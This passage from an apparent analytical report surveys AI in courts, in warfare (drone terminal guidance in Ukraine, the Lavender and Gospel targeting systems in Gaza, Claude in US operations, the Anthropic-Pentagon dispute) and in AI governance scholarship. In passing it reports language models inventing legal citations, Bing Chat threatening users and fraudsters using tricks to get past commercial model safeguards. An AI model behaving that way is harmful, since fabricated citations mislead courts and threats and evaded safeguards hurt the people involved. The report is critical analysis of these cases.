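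The damages cap is a better argument for flexibility. In 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional. Fourteen state supreme courts have rejected caps of this kind. Those courts were applying their constitutions, so a strict follower of the law could have reached the same result. But someone first had to be troubled enough by the old result to challenge it, and a court that never hesitates over a rule may give lawyers less encouragement to try.

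A well-written opinion is also weak evidence of good judging. James Grimmelmann and colleagues argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that experiments with language models have shown only that persuasive legal prose can exist without legal reasoning behind it. The objection also applies to human judges to some extent. None of the 31 judges in the war crimes appeal mentioned sympathy, though it appears to have influenced them, and three gave reasons that supported the opposite of their decision, which GPT-4o never did.

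These experiments support using AI to check whether a judge has missed a rule or got a date wrong. They can't show whether a defendant is owed a human decision. Each experiment also tested only one case, and 200 runs of GPT-5 are more like repeated answers from one judge than answers from 200 judges.

### Bail scores and the judges who read them

Courts have much longer experience with simpler software. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and a risk score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. The Public Safety Assessment, used in many American courts, bases its score for missing court on a few recorded facts:

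- One point for another charge that was already pending
- One point for a past conviction
- Two points for one missed hearing in the past two years, or four for more than one
- One point for an older missed hearing

The point total, from 0 to 7, converts to a score from 1 to 6. A defendant with a pending charge, a past conviction and one recent missed hearing has four points, which converts to a score of 4.

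Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) that a more sophisticated score could have cut the number of defendants jailed before trial by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. They used several hundred thousand cases from New York City, and "crime" in this calculation mainly meant failing to return to court.

Simulations like this are hard to check because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. One of the study's tests got around this by comparing lenient and strict judges. Suppose lenient judges release 90 defendants in 100, strict judges release 80, and defendants are assigned to judges at random. The researchers can take the lenient judges' 90, use the model to pick ten more to jail, and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judges' 80. If fewer of the model's 80 miss court, the model chose better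 than the strict judges did.

The result still depends on judges following the model's recommendations. Posner and Saran also point out that New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, but many judges considered the seriousness of the crime and public safety as well. The model may have outperformed the judges partly because they had goals other than preventing flight.

When real judges received scores, the gains were much smaller. Kentucky made risk scores compulsory in bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that releases rose only slightly, that missed hearings and pretrial crime also rose, and that judges gradually returned to their previous practices.

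Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac then studied sentencing in Virginia, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because young people got higher scores, as they reoffend more, but judges treated youth as a reason for mercy. A judge who overrides the score for this reason isn't necessarily misjudging the risk of reoffending.

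### Why a score can't be fair in every way

Critics and defenders of risk scores often define fairness differently. A score is calibrated if people with the same rating reoffend at the same rate, whatever their group. It has equal error rates if it wrongly labels the same share of each group. If the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score can't meet both definitions.

Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A reoffend, compared with 20 of 100 in group B. In both groups, 60 per cent of people rated high risk and 10 per cent of those rated low risk reoffend, so the risk score is calibrated.

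| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 80, of whom 48 reoffend | 20, of whom 12 reoffend |
| Rated low risk | 20, of whom 2 reoffend | 80, of whom 8 reoffend |
| Wrongly rated high, among people who don't reoffend | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Wrongly rated low, among people who do reoffend | 2 of 50 (4%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

A harmless person in group A is more than six times as likely to be rated high risk as a harmless person in group B. Suppose the designers equalise the error rates, so that the score catches 80 per cent of reoffenders in each group and wrongly flags 20 per cent of everyone else. In group A, 50 people are then rated high risk and 40 of them (80 per cent) reoffend. In group B, 32 people are rated high risk and 16 of them (50 per cent) reoffend. The same rating now implies a different risk in each group, so a judge who jails everyone rated high risk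 will jail people in group B on much weaker grounds.

This conflict was behind a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some American courts use. ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as higher risk. The company answered that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups, and the two claims could both be true.

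The same arithmetic applies to human judges, although their error rates are harder to calculate. The data may also be wrong, because developers usually train scores on arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol. A score calibrated to arrests would hide that distortion.

The judge still decides in these courts. Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not let it determine the sentence.

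### Invented citations and machine-written claims

Litigants did not need a court's permission to start using AI. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material AI had invented. It grew from about 120 cases in May 2025 to more than 500 by the end of that year, and many involve people without a lawyer.

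The database is good evidence that AI-written text reaches courts in many countries, but it counts only the mistakes that somebody caught. Better models invent fewer cases, so the count could fall even as AI-written filings multiply. It could also rise just because judges have learned to check for invented cases.

The overload scenario requires AI to increase the number of claims, which is harder to show. Somebody who uses a chatbot to write a complaint might have sued anyway with a template from a library. American federal courts record which plaintiffs have no lawyer, but not whether they used AI to write their complaints. Even if self-represented claims rose sharply, researchers would have to test whether AI was the cause, for instance by comparing disputes that a chatbot can easily write up with disputes that depend on expert witnesses.

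Even a small increase in claims could cause serious delays. Suppose a court receives 1,000 claims a month and can decide 1,050. If AI increases the number of claims by 10 per cent, the court falls behind by 50 a month, or 600 a year, and the delay keeps growing. Courts can raise filing fees or dismiss hopeless claims faster, but higher fees also keep out poor people with good claims, and a long, fluent complaint takes longer to recognise as hopeless than a short, muddled one.

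Humans still file all these claims, because the AI agents that Kolt imagines as litigants can't yet sue in their own names.

### AI arbitrators and AI drafts

Automated judging has advanced furthest where the parties can agree to it. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private organisation that settles disputes outside court, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction cases decided on documents alone. The software analyses the claims and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews and can change before issuing it. Posner expects such systems to spread in private arbitration before they do in courts, because they could make decisions much faster and cheaper.

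Chinese courts use AI on a larger scale. Their systems find similar cases and draft documents, and can warn a judge whose proposed sentence is outside the usual range. In 2024, a court in Shenzhen introduced a language model that helps judges through the stages of a case, including drafting the judgment. The Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI may assist judges but must not decide in their place, and that the judge remains responsible. The sentencing warnings could still influence decisions, since a judge who departs from the usual range may have to explain why to a superior.

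Surveys suggest that most US federal judges use AI in some way, according to the University of Chicago Law School. One appeal judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and disclosed this in an opinion, though the case was decided on other grounds. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious practice, "simulated judgments", in which a model helps write the opinion while the judge still controls the decision and is responsible for it.

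Human judges can fail to catch errors in orders drafted with the help of AI. Two federal judges, one in New Jersey and one in Mississippi, issued error-filled orders that their staff had used AI to help draft. Both judges withdrew their orders in 2025.

The record therefore supports a version of automated judging in which software does a growing share of the work and a person signs the decision. There is strong evidence that AI can handle disputes under clear rules, and arbitration shows that some parties will accept this arrangement. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia did not always follow the risk scores they were given, which offers some reassurance that people don't simply obey a machine. But a judge can override a score in a sentence or two, whereas rejecting a reasoned ten-page draft means writing another one, and a judge with a growing backlog will have less time to do that.

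## AI in current wars

Armies use AI in drones and to produce lists of targets. An officer who approves a target from such a list is in much the same position as a judge who signs a decision drafted by AI, but the officer usually has less time, and the person affected can't appeal. The evidence on these systems is hard to assess because most of the data are secret, manufacturers have products to sell, and each side in a war may exaggerate its own technology or its enemy's.

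### When a drone loses its pilot

The pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine usually watches video from the drone's camera and steers by radio. Defenders jam the radio by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. The link often fails close to the target, because the jammers are nearby and the drone is flying so low that hills and buildings block the signal. Suppose a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour loses its link 400 metres from a truck moving at 36 kilometres an hour. The drone needs about 14 seconds to cover that distance, and in that time the truck will have moved about 140 metres.

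Onboard guidance takes over for this last stretch. The pilot marks the truck on the screen while the link still works. A small computer on the drone then tracks the truck from one video frame to the next and steers to keep it in the centre of the picture. The computer needs no signal from the pilot, so jamming the link no longer stops the attack. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian explainer, discusses decoys as another defence. When software chooses the target instead of the pilot, a decoy only has to fool the software.

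Some drones help find the target. A user quoted by Vasyl Martyshchenko in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* describes software that draws a box around a target a kilometre away, before the user can see it. According to UNN's *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (2026), AI also helps drones and missiles navigate and correct their route under jamming.

Both armies have a low-tech alternative to AI, which is to fly drones that unroll a fibre-optic cable behind them. Radio jamming can't affect the cable, and the pilot stays in control until impact, but the cable limits range and can snag. AI therefore adds less where a cable would have worked.

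### Where the hit rates come from

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. An army that needed eight or nine drones for a target could then manage with one or two. Her figures are the most widely quoted, and appear in a report that drew on interviews with people in Ukraine's armed forces, government and arms industry.

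These numbers don't come from a controlled trial, and crews may save their guided drones for clear targets in good weather, or the best units may get them first. The size of the gain also depends on the starting point. Researchers at RUSI reported in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's pilot-steered drones failed to reach their targets, so 20 to 40 per cent got there. If the true figure without AI is 30 per cent, a rise to 75 per cent makes each drone two and a half times as likely to reach its target. If it is 15 per cent, the same rise makes each drone five times as likely. Some hits won't destroy anything, especially against armoured vehicles.

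The effect on total losses is harder still to estimate. The RUSI researchers estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment, but most of those drones had no AI guidance at the time. If one drone in ten had AI guidance and hit 75 per cent of the time, while the others hit 15 per cent of the time, the guided drones would score 36 per cent of all hits. Neither army publishes its hit rates or the share of its drones that have AI guidance, so outsiders cannot say how many losses AI has caused.

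### How much choice people keep

| Arrangement | What a person decides | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot marks a target and software finishes the attack | Which target to attack, and when | Well documented on both sides |
| Software points out targets and the pilot picks one | Whether to attack what the software has found | Accounts from Ukrainian users |
| Software searches an area and attacks what it recognises | The area and the type of target | Isolated reports, many from interested parties |

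Only the last of these is a fully autonomous weapon. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in June 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. The agency had examined captured drones, so its description of the hardware deserves some weight. But examining the hardware can't establish how often the drones chose targets without a pilot, and Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons sound advanced.

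ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' view that armed drones have attacked independently in a few instances but that nobody has deployed them widely. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sounds more alarmed, calling autonomous weapons "already a reality" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The accounts differ partly because the ICRC defines autonomous weapons broadly enough to include ships' guns that have fired automatically at incoming missiles since the 1980s.

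The arrangement may change quickly, as the title of *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) suggests. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027. This is a forecast from a leader who is also asking allies for weapons. Still, a drone that can recognise a tank and steer into it already has most of what it needs to attack without a pilot's approval, and a software update might supply the rest.

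### Target lists in Gaza

In Gaza, the main controversy is about software that recommends whom to bomb. The most detailed account is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report for the magazines +972 and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender, which scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known militants. Sharing a chat group with a militant or changing phones often could raise the score. The officers said that early in the war Lavender had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to bomb.

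The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that pace, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The officers also said that a sample check had found Lavender wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, which would be 3,700 people if the rate held for the whole list. Checking a target's sex would not catch most of these errors, such as a male police officer or aid worker flagged because of his contacts.

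The Israeli military replied that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently to make sure it meets the conditions in international law and the military's own orders.

Both accounts describe software that organises information about people and analysts who review it, but they differ on how thorough the review was. Testimony from six officers can't establish what every unit did, and soldiers may not have followed the written rule. Logs of how long analysts spent on each name, and how many names they rejected, would do much to settle the question, but the military hasn't published any.

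Abraham's sources also said that commanders accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant targeted in the early weeks, though the military disputed their account of its policy. If the sources' account is right, many civilians would have died even with a perfect target list, because people, not the software, set that limit. AI mattered here mostly because it increased the number of targets. A human staff that found a few hundred junior militants a year could not have applied such a limit to tens of thousands.

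### Claude in American operations

US forces have used language models for intelligence and planning. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that they had used Anthropic's Claude, through software from the contractor Palantir, in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The report didn't establish what Claude contributed. The newspaper later reported that US Central Command used Claude during the strikes on Iran that began on 28 February, to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The Washington Post's sources said that the Pentagon's Maven system, which included Claude, had suggested and ranked hundreds of targets.

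These accounts rest largely on unnamed sources. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed more generally that AI tools could cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds, and said that people still decided what to shoot. Using a model to summarise 500 intelligence reports, for example, may save a lot of time without affecting the choice of targets. So there is good evidence that AI was used in the Iran campaign, weaker evidence about Claude's role, and almost none about whether its suggestions were better than those of the analysts it helped.

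### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over the terms of use while the military was using Anthropic's model. The company had loosened its rules for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei three days to accept. Anthropic refused, and in early March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

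Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon worried that a supplier's restrictions might make a model stop working during an operation. That worry is reasonable for any army that depends on software it doesn't control, but it is a better reason to choose another supplier than to punish Anthropic.

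The phrase "any lawful use" would have left the limits to American law, which doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a defence secretary can change a directive. Anthropic's contract was therefore one of the few limits the government couldn't change on its own, but it was a weak one because the Pentagon had other suppliers. Within days of Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified use, and said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force.

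Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that the ruling leaves the Pentagon free to use another supplier.

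On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but the wider bans are blocked.

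According to the theory of AI-enabled coups, replacing soldiers with machines that obey every order removes a check on power, because soldiers can refuse. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over Claude shows how a government may react when a supplier tries to make its AI refuse some uses. It doesn't show that the Pentagon planned to use Claude for autonomous killing or mass surveillance, since a military may want to avoid restrictions without having a particular use in mind.

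### The talks in Geneva

An international treaty could set limits that no single government or supplier controls. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The chair of a group of experts told a United Nations committee that the group had adopted a report on 4 September 2026 after three years of work. The ICRC had called the draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

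Members of a UN arms conference met in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. On 21 November, they gave experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

| States | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
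| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Proposed negotiating a binding protocol |
| United States | Preferred voluntary norms |
| Russia | Held that existing law is enough, and raised procedural objections |
| Israel | Opposed binding rules |

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. About a dozen states were opposed. Before the conference, the group had put the number of supporting or open states at 130, as Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. That count must include states outside the convention, since it exceeds the convention's membership.

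*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank during the last night. The majority first wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday this had become a "framework protocol", and later an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the draft still provided for negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and by half past three both had been removed. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed to AFP that some countries had rejected "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). He said the next two years should clarify which weapons states can forbid and which they can only regulate.

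In a 2022 paper for international talks on autonomous weapons, China supported banning "unacceptable" ones, which it described as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want a weapon with all these features, and a ban based on that definition would leave almost every drone in Ukraine legal.

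The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on any whose effects people can't adequately predict or control. Drones whose pilots mark each target would probably remain legal under such a ban. But an inspector could hardly tell them from drones that select targets automatically, because the only difference may be in the software.

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must now seek them elsewhere. Governments did this with landmines, and most countries gave them up under the resulting 1997 treaty, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same difficulty. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* discusses how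 a country fighting for survival should weigh ethics against its need for such weapons.

### Have machines replaced soldiers?

In Ukraine, ground robots do some of the most dangerous jobs, such as carrying ammunition and bringing back the wounded. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured a Russian position and its defenders using only drones and ground robots. The claim comes from the brigade itself, and its soldiers operated the machines remotely.

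Neither Ukraine's army nor Russia's has become small as a result. Zelenskyy put Ukraine's forces at 880,000 in January 2025, and Russia was paying large bonuses to attract recruits. Drones need pilots, mechanics, drivers and people who can handle explosives. If a crew launches 20 drones a day and AI raises its hits from three to 15, the army could do the same damage with a fifth of the crews, or five times the damage with all of them. An army that is short of ammunition and facing a larger enemy will nearly always choose to do more damage. The claim that AI lets states fight with few soldiers therefore has little support so far, though a country that isn't fighting for survival might choose to use fewer crews.

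AI may have reduced the need for personnel most clearly at headquarters. A 2024 report by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University described a US Army corps that used the Maven system in exercises and matched the output of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting staff with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. This comparison relies on the corps's own assessment, and an exercise is easier than a war. If it is even roughly right, AI has so far done more to replace targeting staff than frontline troops.

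### Have decisions outrun human control?

The same corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to attack or dismiss. If 20 people shared them equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That is more than Abraham's sources said they spent in Gaza, but it is very little time to question a recommendation.

Nobody has documented a flash war between automated systems. In these records, the pressure on human control comes mostly from the number of targets, not the speed of the enemy. Israeli officers approved a name in 20 seconds because software had supplied more names than they could examine and commanders wanted to use them. Hamas did not impose that time limit, since the target was often at home and would still have been there ten minutes later. An army could fix this by hiring more reviewers or accepting fewer targets, but neither would help against an enemy whose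 drones react in milliseconds.

In Ukraine, the drone has sole control for a few seconds, after a pilot has marked the target. This is a real loss of control because the pilot can't call off the attack if a child runs into the road, though a soldier who fires an ordinary shell can't either. The claim that AI makes decisions too fast for human control is therefore partly true of target lists, largely untrue of drones whose targets are marked by a pilot, and untested in the crises that worry strategists most, those between nuclear powers.

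### Civilian harm

Supporters of military AI expect better identification to spare civilians, and critics expect errors and carelessness to kill more of them. Both can be right, because AI could reduce the deaths per strike while increasing the number of strikes. If an air force carries out 100 strikes that kill two civilians each, 200 die. If AI halves the deaths per strike but lets the air force find and strike 500 targets, 500 die. An air force that reported only deaths per strike could truthfully claim an improvement even though total deaths had risen.

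Accurate weapons also don't protect civilians from attackers who want to hit them or don't care whether they do. UN monitors found that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in Ukraine in January 2025 than any other weapon, including 27 per cent of the deaths. Pilots watching live video flew most of those drones. Replacing the pilots with software could increase civilian casualties, because the software may mistake a farmer's van for a military one, or reduce them if the designers restricted it to attacking tanks.

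The available evidence doesn't show which effect is larger. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 deaths by the end of 2025, but the count doesn't separate civilians from fighters or show which deaths followed an AI recommendation. A fair test would compare deaths from similar strikes by the same army, planned with and without AI, but the armies have not released their records of how they chose each target. Investigators can sometimes establish who died in a particular building, but they can't tell from evidence at the site whether a person or a program added it to the target list.

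## How AI governance scholars have judged the scenarios

Much of the disagreement among AI governance scholars is about how quickly people and institutions will use what AI models can do. They also disagree about how much harm is due to AI, how much proof a government needs before it acts, and whether detailed scenarios deserve the attention they get.

### The speed of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for slow change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform society over decades even if models improve fast. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, not unimportant.

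Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, innovation and diffusion. In Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, a language model is an invention and an AI code editor is an innovation. Diffusion starts when individuals build simple apps with the editor, and continues as people change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they rebuilt their floor plans around many small motors, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor had also reviewed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people, including criminal risk scores, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

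The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that gradual effects don't make a technology normal, because the effects may be gradual only at first. A forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, suggests that "normal" is the wrong word if Narayanan expects AI to replace people in much of what they do within a few decades.

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They thought it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 had won them supporters, since their argument is about institutions, not any one model. In a joint statement that November, they and the AI 2027 team agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI", and that such a system would not be normal if companies deployed it soon. This moved much of the dispute back to capability.

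Events in 2026 have given both sides evidence. Coding agents spread very quickly, and annualised revenue from Claude Code alone had passed $2.5 billion by April, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). But in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) sees no large effects on GDP or employment so far.

The argument is also strong for AI judges but much weaker for scams and for armies whose mistakes harm other people. Institutions are slow to adopt AI largely because they have to answer for its mistakes, and fraudsters don't. Habits and costs can still slow criminals' adoption, though, and the forum study found that beginners gained little from AI.

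Diffusion hardly slows AI research inside an AI company, because the company can use a new model on the day it finishes training. AI 2027 depends on companies using their models this way. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that hospitals, ministries and armies would still have to adopt the resulting models. That is a good answer about economic effects, but it does little to address danger from the company's own systems or from a government that takes them over.

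Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) more broadly criticises "speculative non-fiction about AGI" for its sweeping visions of institutions about to be transformed. But a review in Jotwell, where law professors discuss recent scholarship, notes that the thesis that change will be slow gives no reason to delay laws against harms that already exist, such as deepfakes.

### What AI adds to a scam

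A scam that uses AI might have happened without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for working out what difference AI makes (its marginal effect) in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They designed the steps for open models, which anyone can download, but the steps also work for other AI.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies and found only one complete, a study of AI-made child sexual abuse material. They stressed that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. One of the seven was by Julian Hazell, who in 2023 had language models write tailored phishing emails to more than 600 British members of Parliament but did not send them. The table gives Kapoor and colleagues' rating of Hazell's study and what later evidence adds.

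| Step | Hazell's study | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Complete | Small groups can use AI to write to victims and call them |
| Measure the existing risk | Partial | Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses from online crime in 2025, mostly in complaints that don't mention AI |
| Assess existing defences | Missing | Spam filters, delayed transfers and a shortage of money mules all limit fraud |
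| Show the marginal risk | Missing | In one trial AI emails did as well as experts' emails and far better than generic ones |
| Ask how easily defences can improve | Partial | Banks can delay more transfers, but nobody has measured how fast fraudsters adapt |
| State the uncertainties | Missing | Clicks may not become payments, and nobody knows how many fraudsters use AI |

The result of the fourth step depends on what open models are compared with. A government deciding whether to restrict them should compare them with commercial models, not with human writers. In the trial on older Californians, commercial models wrote successful phishing emails, which suggests that open models add little to that task. Open models may help more with an operation that has to run for months, since forum users found that tricks for getting past commercial safeguards soon stopped working.

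Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that email filters can catch phishing whether a person or a machine wrote it. They were much more pessimistic about fake sexual images of real people, where open models had already done clear harm and they saw no good defence.

Marginal effects can mislead when each new model is compared only with the last. If ten successive releases each make fraud 10 per cent easier, no single release looks alarming, but together they make it about 2.6 times as easy (1.1¹⁰). An analyst can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the year before ChatGPT, which the framework allows.

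The conclusions also go out of date. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from open models finding software flaws to be low. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically. The hacking results of 2026 cast doubt on both assumptions, although most of those results came from closed models.

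### How much proof a rule needs

Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a 2025 article in *Science* by 20 authors, added that policy should itself speed up the production of evidence.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) answered the 2024 version in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They worry that existing evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure, that have happened before and that companies choose to disclose, though they don't object to evidence itself. For example, after Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. The space shuttle Challenger's record looked reassuring because it had flown nine successful missions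 before the one that killed its crew.

Casper and colleagues' solution is to distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules govern how they go about it. A ban on selling voice-cloning software would be a substantive rule, while a requirement that the seller report how many accounts it closes for fraud would be a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone the ban, but argue that it is a reason to introduce the reporting requirement now, because otherwise the evidence may never be collected.

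They list 15 measures of this kind, including registration of the largest models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine as of February 2025. Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one, a government institute that studies AI.

One objection is that these measures would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already promised to take the most demanding ones. Another objection is that reporting rules lead to heavier regulation. They answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers, which is the purpose of evidence. A harder problem is that the people most likely to misuse AI won't file reports. The rules would not reveal a gang running an open model on its own computers, or most military systems.

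The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues had also called for incident reporting and a registry, though without saying what regulators should do with them. The camps differ most over costly rules against harms that haven't happened yet. Suppose a rule costs £10 million a year and has a 20 per cent chance of preventing £100 million in annual losses. Its expected benefit is £20 million a year, so it is worth having even though it will probably prove unnecessary. A legislature that insisted on proof would reject it. But anyone can justify almost any rule this way by inventing a large enough loss, so both the probability and the size of the loss need some support.

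The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". It treats several points as established. Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, although data on how often they do so are poor. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers use it in hacking. In experiments, AI-written text can persuade people as well as human writing, but its real-world use for manipulation was not yet widespread. The experts left open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The report covers general-purpose AI, so it offers little on predictive policing or autonomous weapons. It came out in February, before the year's biggest advances in hacking.

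### The model behind AI 2027

AI 2027 came with a statistical model of when AI could do the work of the best programmers. A physicist who writes under the name titotal criticized that model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025).

The main target was a curve to which the forecasters gave about 40 per cent of the probability. It starts with a time horizon of 15 minutes that doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings that could ever happen is then

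4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever the starting point, so even an AI that could do only a nanosecond of human work in early 2025 would pass any threshold before the end of 2029. The critique also includes six curves that arguably fit the data, if some points can be ignored for a plausible reason. Their dates for superhuman programming range from mid-2026 to never.

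The AI 2027 team paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes and dropped one of its arguments for the curve, but kept its main conclusion. In its longer answer, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the team said the errors did not make the model bad. It also defended using judgment where data are lacking, because a forecast limited to what has been measured would leave out some of the most important influences.

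The team has since become more critical of the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows which horizon would amount to full automation of coding. They added forecasts based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on company revenue. Three months later the revised model proved wrong too, this time because it underestimated how much progress would accelerate. Even its most aggressive version had assigned less than a 4 per cent chance to the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report on Anthropic.

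So titotal was right that the model was fragile, but this didn't mean its dates were too early, since a fragile model can err in either direction. Titotal's advice to prefer plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty is sensible. For instance, a bank that can delay suspicious transfers is better off whether capable fraud agents arrive next year or in ten years.

### Why a detailed story feels likely

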